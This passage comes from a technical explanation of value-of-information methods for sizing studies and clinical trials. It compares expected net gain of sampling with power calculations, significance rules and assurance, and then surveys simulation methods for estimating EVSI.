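If the decision affects N people, each with the same stakes, the analyst wants the smallest total of N·A/n and c·n. Doubling the study halves the expected loss from wrong decisions and doubles the cost of data. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

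n = √(N·A / c).

A population four times as large therefore justifies a study about twice as large. Halving the cost per observation has the same effect as doubling the population.

For the company, this formula gives 265 instead of 186 because it ignores the prior, which supplies some of the information in a small study. Subtracting three-quarters of the prior's weight, or 75 observations, gives 190, which is much closer. The next table gives exact results when the company's gains and losses are multiplied by a constant, as they would be if it had more or fewer sites, while the study's costs stay the same.

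| Stakes, relative to the original | Best number of observations | ENGS ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 0 |
| 0.5 | 109 | about 0 |
| 1 | 186 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 760 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 2,570 | 73.8 |

With stakes a hundred times greater, the best study is only about 14 times larger, and its total cost is about 3% of the EVPI. But keeping the study at 186 observations would reduce the net gain from $74 million to $52 million. With stakes a tenth as large, no observation is worth more than about $650, which is less than it costs, so even a study with no fixed cost would lose money.

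Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, prove the square-root rule for many kinds of data and for any smooth measure of value that increases with a treatment's effect. They extend a result that Cheng and co-authors proved for trials that count successes. In their model, the main drawback of a larger trial may be that more participants receive the worse treatment and fewer patients remain outside the trial to benefit from its findings, rather than the money it costs.

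In the simplest case there are 100 patients in all. The old treatment is known to work half the time, and the new one is equally likely to have any success rate from 0 to 1. A participant who gets the new treatment has an expected success rate of 0.5. If doctors knew which treatment was better and used it, the expected success rate would be 0.625, so each participant gives up to 0.125 of expected success. The constant A is half the variance of one outcome at the break-even point, which is 0.25, times the prior density there, which is 1, so A is also 0.125. The formula gives √100 = 10 participants, and the exact optimum is 9.

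A larger example concerns a vaccine against the bacterium Hib for Navajo children. About 5,400 are born each year, so a 20-year horizon covers 108,000. To minimise the expected number of cases, the trial should give 3,162 children the vaccine and 1,585 a placebo, with more in the vaccine group because the prior favours the vaccine. The square-root formula gives 3,524 and 2,089, about 18% too many in total, but this raises the expected number of cases over 20 years only from 416.9 to 417.4.

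Stallard and colleagues show that discounting leads to the same rule. If each patient counts for 0.999 times as much as the one before, the weights add to 1,000, and for large numbers the best trial is approximately the one for a fixed population of 1,000. The same arithmetic applies if there is a 0.1% chance after each patient that a new treatment will arrive and end the comparison. In another of their examples, the best trial has 111 patients for a population of about 3,000 and 704 patients for a population of a little over 100,000.

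Most methods of designing trials ignore the size of the population, according to *Recent advances in methodology for clinical trials in small populations*. Its analysis of a trial registry found that late-stage trials were smaller in the rarest diseases, but earlier trials were about the same size regardless of prevalence. Practical limits on recruitment could explain the smaller late-stage trials just as well as a judgement about value could.

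In very small populations, the fixed cost can rule out a trial. *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* works through a case with a fixed cost of $1 million and a prior that strongly favours the new treatment. For populations below about 3,000 patients, the best choice is to approve the treatment without a trial. Above that, the best trial size grows roughly with the square root of the population.

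### Trials sized by their net gain

Claxton and Posnett (1996) brought this reasoning to health economists in *An economic approach to clinical trial design and research priority‐setting*. They objected that the usual way of choosing a sample size ignores both the cost and the benefit of additional data, and so can lead to arbitrary or unlimited sizes.

Claxton's *The Value of Clinical Information* (1996) sets two conditions for a proposed trial. The EVPI for the whole population must exceed the cost of the research, and the ENGS at the best size must be positive. Checking the first condition first is useful because EVPI is much easier to calculate than EVSI. For example, if the company expected to lose $8 million from the new process instead of $2 million, its EVPI of $34,000 would be less than the fixed cost of $100,000, and it would not need to calculate EVSI for any size.

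*The value of information and optimal clinical trial design* (Willan and Pinto, 2005) gave equations for the trial size that maximises the value of a trial minus its cost, which Homer's team later used. *Determining optimal sample sizes for multi-stage randomized clinical trials* (Willan and Kowgier, 2008) extended the equations to multi-stage trials and applied them to a trial of when to turn babies in the breech position. Heath and colleagues report that the prior came from a pilot with 116 women in each group, and that the analysis valued each avoided Caesarean at $1,000 and assumed 100,000 breech presentations a year in North America for 20 years. The best single-stage trial had 345 women per group, a budget of $1.6 million and an expected net gain of about $736,000. A two-stage trial would roughly double that gain.

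*Pharmacist-led management of chronic pain in primary care* (Neilson, Bruhn and colleagues, 2015) shows which inputs matter most. The pilot trial compared usual care with a service in which a pharmacist reviewed the patient's medicines and prescribed, and another in which the pharmacist reviewed them and advised the patient's doctor. It had complete data on only 125 patients, and its estimates were too imprecise to show whether either service was worth its cost.

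To size a full trial, they assumed that 540,000 new patients would be affected each year for 30 years. They calculated the annual figure from the rate at which adults develop chronic pain, the share whose pain persists and the share who take medication for it. They put the fixed cost at £1.4 million and the cost per participant at £220. The best trial size depended on the service and on the threshold, the price placed on a quality-adjusted life year.

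| Comparison with usual care | £20,000 threshold | £30,000 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist prescribing | 780 per group | 690 per group |
| Pharmacist review | 540 per group | 460 per group |

Halving or doubling either the number of patients affected or the recruitment cost did not change any of these sizes. This result differs from the square-root rule, which assumes that the cost of an extra participant does not depend on the population size, N. If the main cost is delay, both that cost and the value of the information grow in proportion to N, so N cancels out.

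The speed of recruitment should then matter instead, because it determines how much delay each participant adds. At the £20,000 threshold, doubling the recruitment rate raised the best size for the prescribing trial from 780 to 1,110 per group, and halving the rate lowered it to 550. Both changes are close to a factor of √2, as expected if delay is the main cost.

The time horizon also had a large effect. The best size for the prescribing trial fell from 780 per group with a 30-year horizon to 440 with 20 years and 300 with 10. A comparison between two ways of organising care may not stay relevant for 30 years, so 780 is better read as the top of a range.

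The results for recruitment speed and time horizon at £30,000 are less reliable because they seem to contain an error in the published table. They are identical for the two services, although the original trial sizes differ, and they imply that doubling the recruitment rate would reduce the size of the prescribing trial from 690 to 670.

### Why a higher threshold can lower the best size

The optimal size of both pharmacist trials falls when the threshold, the price the health service places on health, rises from £20,000 to £30,000, even though each mistake then costs the service more.

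The threshold affects both the cost of a mistake and how close the decision is. Suppose a treatment costs £2,000 more than the old one and adds 0.1 of a quality-adjusted life year, with a standard deviation of 0.03. At a threshold of £20,000, the expected benefit exactly offsets the cost, and perfect information is worth £239 per patient. At £10,000, the treatment is almost certainly too expensive, and perfect information is worth about 3 pence. At £30,000, the treatment is probably worthwhile, and perfect information is worth £60, falling to £24 at £40,000. The value of research therefore peaks where the options are tied and falls on either side, even though a mistake of a given size in health terms costs more as the threshold rises.

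If the evidence leaves real doubt about whether a treatment improves health at all, the value of further research will start to rise again once the threshold is high enough.

In the pharmacist trials, both services already looked worthwhile at £20,000. The pilot's adjusted averages imply an expected net benefit over six months of about £61 per patient for prescribing and £140 for review. At £30,000 these rise to £130 and £237. The uncertainty around them grows proportionally less, by no more than about half, so a trial's results become less likely to reverse the decision. If patients have to wait for a service until its trial ends, each month of waiting also loses more net benefit. For the same reasons, the best trial of review is smaller than the best trial of prescribing.

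The threshold matters even more in *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size* (Li, Uyei and colleagues, 2018). Li and colleagues considered a trial of counselling to reduce heavy drinking among people with HIV in East Africa. Drinking makes these patients less likely to take their medication and more likely to transmit the virus. The prior for the reduction in unhealthy drinking had a mean of 45% and carried as much weight as 75 participants, a number they took from an earlier study in Kenya. A simulation of the HIV epidemic converted each possible effect into costs and quality-adjusted life years. Each participant would cost $1,140.

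| Threshold per quality-adjusted life year | Best trial if the programme lasts 20 years | ENGS |
|---|---|---|
| $1,014 (average annual income per person) | none | negative for any trial |
| about $1,710 (options tied) | 250 per group | over $11 million |
| $2,473 (main case) | 100 per group | $67,000 |
| $3,042 (three times average income) | none | negative for any trial |

The main case based its threshold on the cost-effectiveness of routine viral testing, which competes for the same money. Raising the threshold to that level from the point where the options tie reduces the best trial size from 500 people to 200 and cuts the net gain by more than 99%. At a threshold of $3,042, the counselling is so likely to be worthwhile that the health service should provide it without a trial.

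If the programme lasted only 10 years, the tie would move to a threshold of $8,000, and at 5 years it would move to $31,000. Both are far above the range that Li, Uyei and colleagues considered plausible for the region, so within that range they recommend no trial for a programme of either length.

A net gain of $67,000 is a weak reason to run the trial in the main case. The 200 participants would cost $228,000, so the EVSI must be about $295,000. If the EVSI fell by even a quarter, the gain would be gone. The prior rests mainly on one study, the analysis leaves out uncertainty about costs, and the simulation adds random error. The case for a trial is much stronger near the tie, where the net gain is about 20 times the cost of recruiting participants.

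## Comparison with power calculations

Most researchers choose a sample size with a power calculation, which doesn't account for the value of the decision or the cost of the data. They plan to test the null hypothesis that a treatment has no effect, and they fix two probabilities in advance. The false-positive rate, usually 5%, is the probability of a statistically significant result when there is no effect. Power, usually 80% or 90%, is the probability of a significant result if the true effect has a stated size. The researchers then choose the smallest study that meets both targets.

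### How the calculation works

Suppose again that n observations have an average x̄ with a standard error of σ/√n. The result is significant if x̄ is more than z_α standard errors above zero. If the true effect is δ, x̄ will pass that mark with the required power only if δ lies a further z_β standard errors above it. So δ must equal (z_α + z_β)·σ/√n, which gives

n = (z_α + z_β)²·(σ/δ)².

A two-sided 5% test allows a 2.5% error in each direction, so z_α is 1.96. For 80% power, z_β is 0.84. In the example of the company deciding whether to replace a process, σ is $40 million. To detect an effect of $4 million, the company needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × (40/4)², or about 785 observations. To detect an effect of $8 million, it needs about 196. For 90% power, it needs 1,051 and 263 respectively.

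Halving the effect size δ quadruples the required sample size, so the choice of δ largely determines the answer. The power calculation also leaves out the cost of the study. A study of 785 observations would cost the company $885,000 and be worth about $710,000, a loss of $175,000. The calculation's answer of 196 is close to 186, the size with the greatest net gain, but this is a coincidence, because the best size depends on the stakes and the power calculation doesn't take them into account.

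*A review of Bayesian perspectives on sample size derivation for confirmatory trials* (Kunzmann, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways of choosing δ. Researchers can use the smallest difference that would matter to patients, but when almost any improvement matters, as with survival in cancer, this leads to enormous trials. Or they can use the effect they expect, which ignores their uncertainty about it. When neither gives a feasible trial, some researchers start from the number of patients they can recruit and work backwards to an effect that yields the desired power. Cost then influences the size of the trial, but nobody has compared that cost with the value of the results.

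A power calculation also needs a null hypothesis. A trial of antibiotics for newborn babies with sepsis had none, because it aimed to rank eight treatments and no baby was eligible for all eight. Turner, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Determining sample size in a personalized randomized controlled (PRACTical) trial*, therefore simulated how many deaths doctors would prevent by using the top-ranked suitable treatment instead of picking one at random. In their main scenario, death rates ranged from 10% to 20% across treatments. A trial of 100 babies achieved 14% of the reduction in deaths that perfect knowledge would bring, and a trial of 10,000 achieved 96%. These percentages resemble the ratio of EVSI to EVPI, but Turner and colleagues assumed fixed death rates in each scenario instead of averaging over a prior.

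### Claxton's case against significance tests

Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, criticized the use of significance tests after the data are collected. He called the rules of inference "arbitrary and entirely irrelevant" to the decisions that economic evaluations are supposed to inform. He argued that a health service should adopt the option with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not its advantage is statistically significant.

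Claxton starts from the fact that the health service has to choose a treatment. If it declines a new one because the evidence is not statistically significant, its patients get the old one and bear any losses that result. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* (2020), a commentary on Claxton's article, adds that a patient who gets the worse treatment loses the same amount whether it is the new one or the old one, so it does not matter which one doctors use now. Under a significance test, however, the health service keeps the old treatment unless the evidence against it is strong.

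Claxton argues that uncertainty matters only to whether to collect more information, which is a separate question from which treatment to use now. A significance test merges the two questions. Researchers who report "no significant difference" may mean that the old treatment should stay, that someone should run a larger trial, or both.

Part of this view is now official. According to *Exploring graphical approaches to assess the impact of an additional trial* (2025), when NICE evaluates a treatment with an economic model, adoption depends on which option has the larger net benefit, not on statistical significance. The American Statistical Association's statement, which the Australian Clinical Trials Alliance (ACTA, 2026) revisited ten years later, advised against basing decisions *only* on whether a p-value passes a threshold. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme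 as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Claxton goes further and would give the threshold no role.

### What a significance rule costs

With 186 observations in the company's example, the new process looks better than the old one if the average result is above 1.1. A significance rule requires a much higher average.

| Rule for adopting the new process | Average result needed | Chance of adopting | Value of the study ($ million) | Value minus cost |
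|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher expected net benefit | 1.1 | 27% | 0.527 | 0.241 |
| Significant at one-sided 5% | 4.8 | 8% | 0.331 | 0.045 |
| Significant at two-sided 5% | 5.7 | 6% | 0.262 | −0.024 |

Under the one-sided rule, there is an 18% chance that the result falls between 1.1 and 4.8, in which case the company would keep the old process even though it expected the new one to be better. Keeping the old process in these cases reduces the study's value by more than a third and its net gain by about four-fifths. Changing the size of the study does not help, because no size gives a net gain above about $45,000 under this rule. Under the two-sided rule, the study costs more than it is worth.

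A result of 1.1 has a one-sided p-value of about 0.36, which most researchers would dismiss as no evidence. But the company started out expecting a loss of $2 million, so under its prior it already needs some evidence before it switches, and the significance rule adds a second, much larger requirement.

The rule does the most harm when the company already expects the new option to be better. Suppose it expected the new process to *gain* $2 million, and so would adopt it by default. If it ran the same study and adopted only after a significant result at the one-sided 5% level, it would be $337,000 worse off on average than if it had adopted without a study, even before paying for the data. This loss arises because the rule stops the company from doing what it thinks best given the data.

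Graves, Barnett and colleagues (2018), in *Smaller clinical trials for decision making*, looked for the same effect in a real trial, TEXT ME, which sent text messages with health advice to people with coronary heart disease. The trial's designers calculated that they needed 704 participants for 90% power to detect a reduction in LDL cholesterol of 4.5 mg/dL. They recruited 710 and found a reduction of 5 mg/dL, with a p-value of 0.04. Graves and colleagues then drew random samples of 100 to 700 participants from the trial's data, 500 times for each size. The result was significant in most samples only at sizes of 500 or more, and even at 700 it was not significant in about 30% of samples. Yet in every sample, an economic model predicted that the programme would save money and improve health.

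They concluded that 100 participants would have been enough to decide on adoption. That conclusion is too strong, because they sampled from a trial that had already found a benefit. To judge a trial of 100 in advance, one would need to know how often it would make a useless programme look worthwhile. They did simulate a programme without benefits, which would waste about $1.5 million on 50,000 patients. But they assumed that it did not reduce risk, and a small trial would have been needed to find that out. They also acknowledge that small trials with positive results may overestimate the true effect, and that TEXT ME may have done so.

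### Objections to dropping the test

Regulators have a reason to insist on limits to error rates. Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026) write in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* that the standard trial design was built to control the probability of approving an ineffective drug. A false approval may do more damage than a false rejection if it exposes patients to side effects or undermines trust in later approvals.

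Claxton's framework can include such damage as part of net benefit. Sokolova and colleagues describe a rule in which wrongly declaring an effect is K times as bad as missing one. The best policy is then to declare an effect only if the probability that there is none is below 1/(1 + K). A regulator who wants that probability to be below 5% treats a false approval as 19 times as bad as a false rejection. A similar calculation shows that, with 186 observations, the one-sided 5% rule would be right for the company if each dollar lost mattered as much as about 14 dollars gained. Some regulators might accept such a ratio. They could then state and defend it, and vary it between a drug for headaches and one for a fatal disease.

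This reply is less convincing when the party that runs the trials profits from approval. A drug company could run many small trials of poor drugs and submit the lucky results. A fixed false-positive rate limits this without requiring the regulator to know what the company believed beforehand. The two aims also conflict. In simulations by Sokolova and colleagues, trials that stopped once further data was no longer worth its cost needed an average of only 14 to 26 patients per group, compared with 42 to 100 for other designs, but they had much lower power. Building the regulator's threshold into the value of the outcome recovered some of the power while still needing fewer patients.

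Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, suggest using significance tests to decide which drugs are serious candidates, and expected value to choose between them. They warn that testing net benefit itself for significance would require infeasibly large samples.

Another objection is that acting on a slight balance of evidence may seem reckless when the decision is hard to reverse. A hospital that buys a scanner, for example, cannot get all its money back if the next trial goes badly. This is a reason to include waiting among the options compared. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* distinguishes approving a treatment while research continues from withholding approval until the research is done. If adopting a treatment involves unrecoverable costs, waiting may be better even when the treatment looks worthwhile.

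The company can make this comparison without a significance test. Suppose it expects to gain $2 million from the new process, could never undo the change and would lose nothing by waiting. Running the study of 186 observations first is worth $241,000 more than adopting at once. If the company would miss out on the new process's gains while it waits, adopting at once can be better, as in the previous section.

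People also disagree about priors, and the disagreement can determine whether a study is worth running. If a colleague at the company expected the new process to lose $4 million instead of $2 million, she would calculate that no study was worth its cost. Both of them would get the same sample size from a power calculation.

They would agree on that number only because the method ignores what they disagree about. Sokolova and colleagues, following earlier work by Inoue and co-authors, show that the power formula implicitly assumes a prior. Suppose the true effect is equally likely to be 0 or δ, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A study with a one-sided 5% false-positive rate and 90% power is then exactly large enough to give a 92.8% chance of the right decision, whatever the value of δ. Sokolova and colleagues conclude that the two approaches are the same calculation with different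 inputs. The equivalence is narrower than that, because the prior has to change every time the researcher picks a new δ, and the 92.8% stays fixed however expensive the data are. Maximising ENGS would raise or lower that percentage according to the cost.

A hidden prior is harder to criticise than an open one and no better founded. When people's priors differ, an analyst can calculate the best study size under each prior. If a sceptic and an enthusiast both favour a study, they can settle on a size between their two answers. If only one does, the calculation at least shows which belief they need to argue about.

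The remaining objection is that many researchers consider it unethical to recruit people for a trial with low power, because participants accept risk and inconvenience in the belief that the trial will produce useful knowledge. However, a trial with low power can still improve a decision, and a trial can also be too large. Kunzmann and colleagues note that an unnecessarily large trial is unethical if the treatment works well and patients in the control group suffer serious harm without it. Graves and colleagues imagine a trial designed for 800 people in which the new treatment is clearly the better choice after 200. The usual rules would require recruiting another 600 people, many of whom would get a treatment that their doctors could no longer recommend.

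An analyst can account for such harms without requiring 80% power. One way is to subtract them from the trial's value, as Stallard and colleagues did by including participants among the patients whose outcomes matter. Some duties to participants cannot be handled by subtraction, because a benefit to future patients may not justify a serious harm to someone who has agreed to take part. The analyst can use those duties to limit which trials are permissible, then look for the permissible trial with the highest ENGS.

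All these replies assume that the people who act on the results will follow expected net benefit. Graves and colleagues doubt this, citing the history of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had put the probability that it reduced deaths above 97.5%. By 1988 there had been 36 trials with 36,974 patients, all confirming this. If doctors will change their practice only after a significant result, an analyst should calculate the value of a trial under that rule, as in the table for the company.

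### Assurance

Assurance is a compromise between power and EVSI. It is the probability that a study will succeed, averaged over the prior, whereas power is calculated for one assumed effect. *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions* (2025) credits the idea to Spiegelhalter and co-authors and the name to O'Hagan and co-authors. Success usually means a significant result, but *Bayesian sample size determination for diagnostic accuracy studies* (2021) notes that it can mean, for example, a posterior probability of at least 95% that the treatment is better.

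With a normal prior and a significance test, the assurance of a study is

A(n) = Φ((m − z_α·σ/√n) / √(s² + σ²/n)).

Sokolova and colleagues use a blood-pressure drug trial to show how power differs from assurance, which is the probability of a significant result averaged over the uncertainty about the effect. Individual results have a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, and the smallest important effect is 5 mmHg. The trial needs about 190 patients per group for 90% power to detect that effect in a two-sided 5% test. Earlier data suggest that the effect is nearer to 10 mmHg, give or take 5. With 90% power for an effect of exactly 10 mmHg, the trial would need only 48 patients per group, but its assurance would be 75% because the true effect might well be smaller. Reaching 90% assurance takes 164 per group.

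Jones, Ades and colleagues (2018) show in *Use of a random effects meta-analysis in the design and analysis* that, as n grows, assurance approaches the prior probability that the hypothesis is true, rather than 100%. They considered a new trial of antibody infusions for severe sepsis, with a prior based on the average effect in 17 earlier studies. Success meant showing that the treatment reduced the odds of death by at least 40%. No trial, however large, could have more than a 91% chance of success. When they instead defined success by the updated average of all the studies, whose results varied widely, the ceiling fell to 32%.

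For the company with an expected loss of $2 million, assurance is 8% at 186 observations and cannot exceed 31% at any sample size. A funder who required 80% assurance would reject every study of the new process, including the one with a net gain of $241,000. That study will probably leave the old process in place, but a success would be worth far more than the study costs.

Assurance also includes the probability of a significant result for a treatment with too little benefit to matter. Kunzmann and colleagues divide assurance into the probabilities of a significant result when the effect is large enough to matter, when it is real but too small to matter, and when there is no benefit. A company that only wants a licence to sell its drug may be content with the total. Regulators should care about the first probability, which Kunzmann and colleagues recommend using alone.

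The choice of prior can change the size of a trial several times over. In *Bayesian design and analysis of two-arm cluster randomised trials using assurance* (2025), one outcome of a planned trial was the proportion of patients who have a blood clot removed. The original power calculation gave 894 patients. 90% assurance required 4,800 patients under one expert's prior, 1,650 under a second expert's, and 3,150 under an average of the two. Both experts' priors were more pessimistic about the effect than the assumption in the power calculation. The trial was already going to recruit between 2,600 and 4,300 patients because of another outcome, so the experts' disagreement mattered less than it might have.

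Assurance accounts for uncertainty about the effect, but it leaves out how much a right or wrong decision is worth and what each patient costs. The target of 80% or 90% is set by convention, as it is for power.

### Three kinds of rule for one study

One kind of study, the validation of a risk prediction model, allows a direct comparison of sample sizes based on precision, assurance and the value of information. Such a model estimates each patient's chance of an event, and a validation study checks how well the model works in a new population. There is usually no null hypothesis to test, so researchers aim for a confidence interval of a certain width around each measure of performance.

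Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, used a model that predicts which patients in hospital with Covid-19 will deteriorate. Its developers had data on 70,349 patients from eight UK regions, and 43% of the patients deteriorated. Sadatsafavi and colleagues considered a hypothetical study to validate the model in London, and based their prior on how much its performance had varied between the other regions.

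They considered four measures. The c-statistic is the probability that a patient who deteriorates has a higher predicted risk than one who does not. The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of patients who deteriorate divided by the number predicted to. The calibration slope shows whether the predicted risks are too extreme or not extreme enough. Net benefit measures the gain from treating patients whose predicted risk is above a threshold, here 20%. At that threshold, the harm of treating one patient unnecessarily is a quarter of the benefit of treating one who needs it.

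| Rule | c-statistic | Observed-to-expected ratio | Calibration slope | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, with assumed true values | 359 | 425 | 1,056 | 149 |
| Precision, averaged over the prior | 351 | 430 | 1,064 | not calculated |
| 90% assurance | 399 | 522 | 1,181 | 306 |

For the first three measures, 90% assurance means a 90% chance that the interval will be no wider than the target. For net benefit, it means a 90% chance that the best strategy in the sample (using the model, treating everyone or treating no one) is also the best for London as a whole. Averaging over the prior barely changes the required sample sizes, because the earlier data left little doubt about most of the measures. Requiring assurance raises the sample sizes by up to about a quarter.

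Meeting every target would require 1,181 patients, more than half of whom are needed only to meet the target for the calibration slope. Sadatsafavi and colleagues used EVSI to judge whether those extra patients were worthwhile. They recommended 522 patients because going from 522 to 1,181 would increase the expected net benefit by only 8.8%.

That recommendation rests on a judgement about diminishing returns, not on finding the size with the greatest ENGS. Finding that size requires estimates of how many patients the decision would affect and what each participant would cost, which the case study leaves out because they depend on the setting. If the decision affected enough patients, an 8.8% gain could easily be worth the cost of another 659 participants.

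They also assumed that London would judge the model on the new data alone and disregard the evidence from the other regions. This follows current practice, but it reduces the value of a study of any given size, because a decision based on both sources would be at least as good on average. For the proportion of patients who deteriorate, the disregarded evidence is equivalent to data on about 280 patients. Sadatsafavi and colleagues question this practice and suggest that researchers could be objective by stating what they already know and how they allow for differences between populations, instead of discarding the earlier evidence.

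## Comparing study designs by simulation

The EVSI formulas for the normal and yes/no cases work because the net benefit depends on a single unknown quantity. Health economists usually face decisions that depend on many unknowns, so they estimate EVSI by simulation. They generate many possible sets of values for the unknowns, simulate the data that a study would produce under each set, and calculate how much those data would improve the decision. They can do this for any study whose data they can simulate, so they can use the same method to compare designs that differ in what they measure, how long they last and whom they recruit.

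### Why most decision models have no formula

*Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice* (Heath, Kunst and colleagues, 2019) describes a small model of a new chemotherapy that works as well as the standard one and has fewer side effects, but costs £420 per patient instead of £110. The model follows patients with side effects day by day for 15 days. Each day, a patient at home may recover or go into hospital, and a patient in hospital may recover or die. The unknowns include the probability of side effects under the standard treatment, how much the new treatment reduces it, the probabilities of moving between states, and the costs and quality of life in each state.

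A decision model of this kind takes one set of values for the unknowns and returns the net benefit of each option. Even this calculation multiplies many uncertain probabilities together, so the net benefit does not follow a normal curve. A trial would also give information about only some of the unknowns, and more about some than others. Calculating EVSI requires averaging the highest expected net benefit over every possible dataset, and there is rarely a formula for that average.

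### Nested Monte Carlo

The most direct method follows the definition of EVSI step by step.

1. Draw one set of values for all the unknowns from the prior.
2. Simulate the dataset that the study would produce if those values were true.
3. Treat the dataset as real and update the prior to a posterior.
4. Draw many sets of values from the posterior, run the decision model on each, and average the net benefit of each option.
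5. Record the highest of these averages.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 many times and average the recorded values.
7. Subtract the expected net benefit of the default action.

The method is slow because step 4 is a loop inside another loop. With S datasets and R posterior draws for each, the analyst must run the decision model S × R times. For a single design, 1,000 datasets with 1,000 draws each require a million runs. The update in step 3 also often needs specialised software.

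Reducing R saves time but biases the estimate upward. For the company deciding whether to replace a process, the exact EVSI of 100 observations is $0.399 million. With only ten posterior draws per dataset, nested Monte Carlo would give $0.443 million on average, however many datasets the analyst simulated. This happens because step 5 keeps the highest average, which favours options whose averages are too high by chance. With 1,000 posterior draws per dataset, the bias almost disappears.

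### The regression method

*Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* (Kunst, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) explains how to use four faster methods. One, by Strong and co-authors, replaces the inner loop with a regression.

1. Draw S sets of values for the unknowns from the prior and run the decision model once on each. Save the net benefit of each option minus that of a fixed comparator, such as the old treatment.
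2. For each set of values, simulate one dataset and reduce it to a summary, such as the average difference between two groups.
3. For each option except the comparator, regress the saved net benefit on the summary, using a flexible curve.
4. Take the fitted values from each regression. For the comparator, they are all zero.
5. In each simulation, find the highest fitted value among the options. Average these maxima.
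6. Average the fitted values of each option over all simulations, and subtract the highest of these averages from the result of step 5.

With g_t(s) for the fitted value of option t in simulation s, the estimate is

EVSI ≈ (1/S)·Σₛ maxₜ g_t(s) − maxₜ (1/S)·Σₛ g_t(s).

Each saved net benefit equals its posterior mean, given the simulated data, plus an error that averages zero. The regression smooths over simulations with similar summaries, which cancels the errors and leaves an estimate of the posterior mean. It needs one model run per simulated dataset, whereas nested Monte Carlo needs thousands to estimate the same mean. Skipping the regression and averaging the maxima of the raw net benefits would give the EVPI instead of the EVSI.

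The company's example is a convenient test for new code. The code first draws θ from a normal distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 4, then draws x̄ from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 4 (40/√100). Regressing θ on x̄ gives a line close to the exact posterior mean, −1 + 0.5x̄. Replacing negative fitted values with zero and averaging should give about 0.399. The standard error is about 0.015 with 10,000 draws and 0.005 with 100,000.

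A straight line is enough here because the prior and the errors are normal. In other problems the curve may fit badly, so the analyst should plot the residuals and look for patterns. Kunst and colleagues warn that a good fit becomes hard to get when the study collects more than five or six outcomes.

The summary must also keep the information that matters. Heath and colleagues simulated quality-of-life scores between 0 and 1 in a model of chronic pain. Summarising the scores by their mean and variance gave the wrong EVSI. The right summary was the geometric means of the scores and of one minus the scores, which together contain all the data's information about the unknowns in that model.

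Health agencies often require a simulation of how uncertain the net benefit is, so many analysts already have the output of step 1. With that output, they can value a study without access to the decision model.

### Three other fast methods

Importance sampling, which Menzies developed, reuses the draws from the prior instead of sampling again from each posterior. For each simulated dataset, the analyst calculates the likelihood of the data under every draw. The posterior mean net benefit is then the average over all the draws, weighted by these likelihoods. The method handles many outcomes, but the analyst must write out the likelihood as a function. It can fail for large studies, where the likelihood of any particular dataset is close to zero and very few draws have any real weight.

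The Gaussian approximation, by Jalal and Alarid-Escudero, regresses net benefit on the unknowns instead of the data. The analyst then moves each simulated value towards its prior mean, to mimic how far a study of size n would move the estimate, and uses the regression to predict net benefit at the new value. The move multiplies the distance from the mean by √(n/(n + n₀)), where n₀ is the number of observations the prior is equivalent to. Once n₀ is known, finding EVSI for another sample size takes almost no time. The method can be inaccurate when n₀ is small.

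Kunst and colleagues give this factor without the square root, which conflicts with the exact formula in the normal case. For the company with 100 observations, leaving out the root would give an EVSI of $167,000 instead of $399,000.

Moment matching, by Heath and co-authors, keeps the nested structure but simulates only 30 to 50 datasets. For each one, the analyst updates the prior, reruns the decision model and records the variance of net benefit. Subtracting the average of these variances from the prior variance gives the variance of the posterior mean. For the company with 100 observations, this variance is 16 − 8 = 8, the square of the preposterior standard deviation. The analyst then averages the simulated net benefits over the unknowns that the study would not inform, and rescales the results to have this variance. The method needs Bayesian software and many model runs, and it can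 be inaccurate for studies with fewer than ten participants. It works best when the unknowns under study account for a large part of the EVPI, ideally more than 40%.

### Accuracy and computing time

Heath and colleagues tested all four methods on the chemotherapy model, the chronic pain model and a model of bowel cancer screening. The table gives the computing time in minutes.

| Model | Nested Monte Carlo | Regression | Importance sampling | Gaussian approximation | Moment matching |
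|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy, one study size | 60,480 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Chronic pain, five sizes | 223,200 | 12 | 86 | 22 | 2.5 |
| Bowel cancer, several sizes | not feasible | 27 | 91 | 7 | 492 |

The nested simulations took 42 and 155 days of processor time, but the usual gap between nested simulation and the fast methods is smaller. Heath and colleagues wanted a nearly exact benchmark, so they used 100,000 datasets with 100,000 posterior draws each. At the same speed, a nested simulation with 1,000 of each would take about six minutes for the chemotherapy model, though the answer would be noisier. The fast methods matter most when the decision model is slow. The bowel cancer model took about 0.12 seconds per run, and moment matching needed 250,000 runs. The smaller nested simulation would need a million, which would take about 33 hours for every study size.

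The times for importance sampling are not quite comparable with the rest, because Heath and colleagues ran it with fewer draws. With all 100,000 draws, it would have taken more than two hours on the chemotherapy model.

They repeated each fast method 200 times on the first two models to measure its accuracy. All the estimates were close to the benchmark. For chemotherapy, only moment matching had a 95% range that included the benchmark, but its estimates were among the most variable. For chronic pain, the ranges for moment matching and importance sampling included the benchmark at every study size, while regression had the narrowest ranges. Methods whose ranges missed the benchmark had small biases that repetition did not remove.

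There was no benchmark for bowel cancer, but the four methods broadly agreed, except that importance sampling failed at 1,500 participants. Agreement is weaker evidence than a benchmark because several of the methods rely on similar regressions. The research team also included the developers of the methods, and a less experienced analyst may choose a poor summary or overlook a bad fit.

### Choosing what to measure

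Before simulating any study, an analyst can find out which unknowns are worth studying. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the expected gain from learning some of the unknowns exactly while the rest stay uncertain. With θ₁ for the unknowns that would be learned,

EVPPI = E over θ₁ of {maxₐ E[NB(a, θ) | θ₁]} − maxₐ E[NB(a, θ)].

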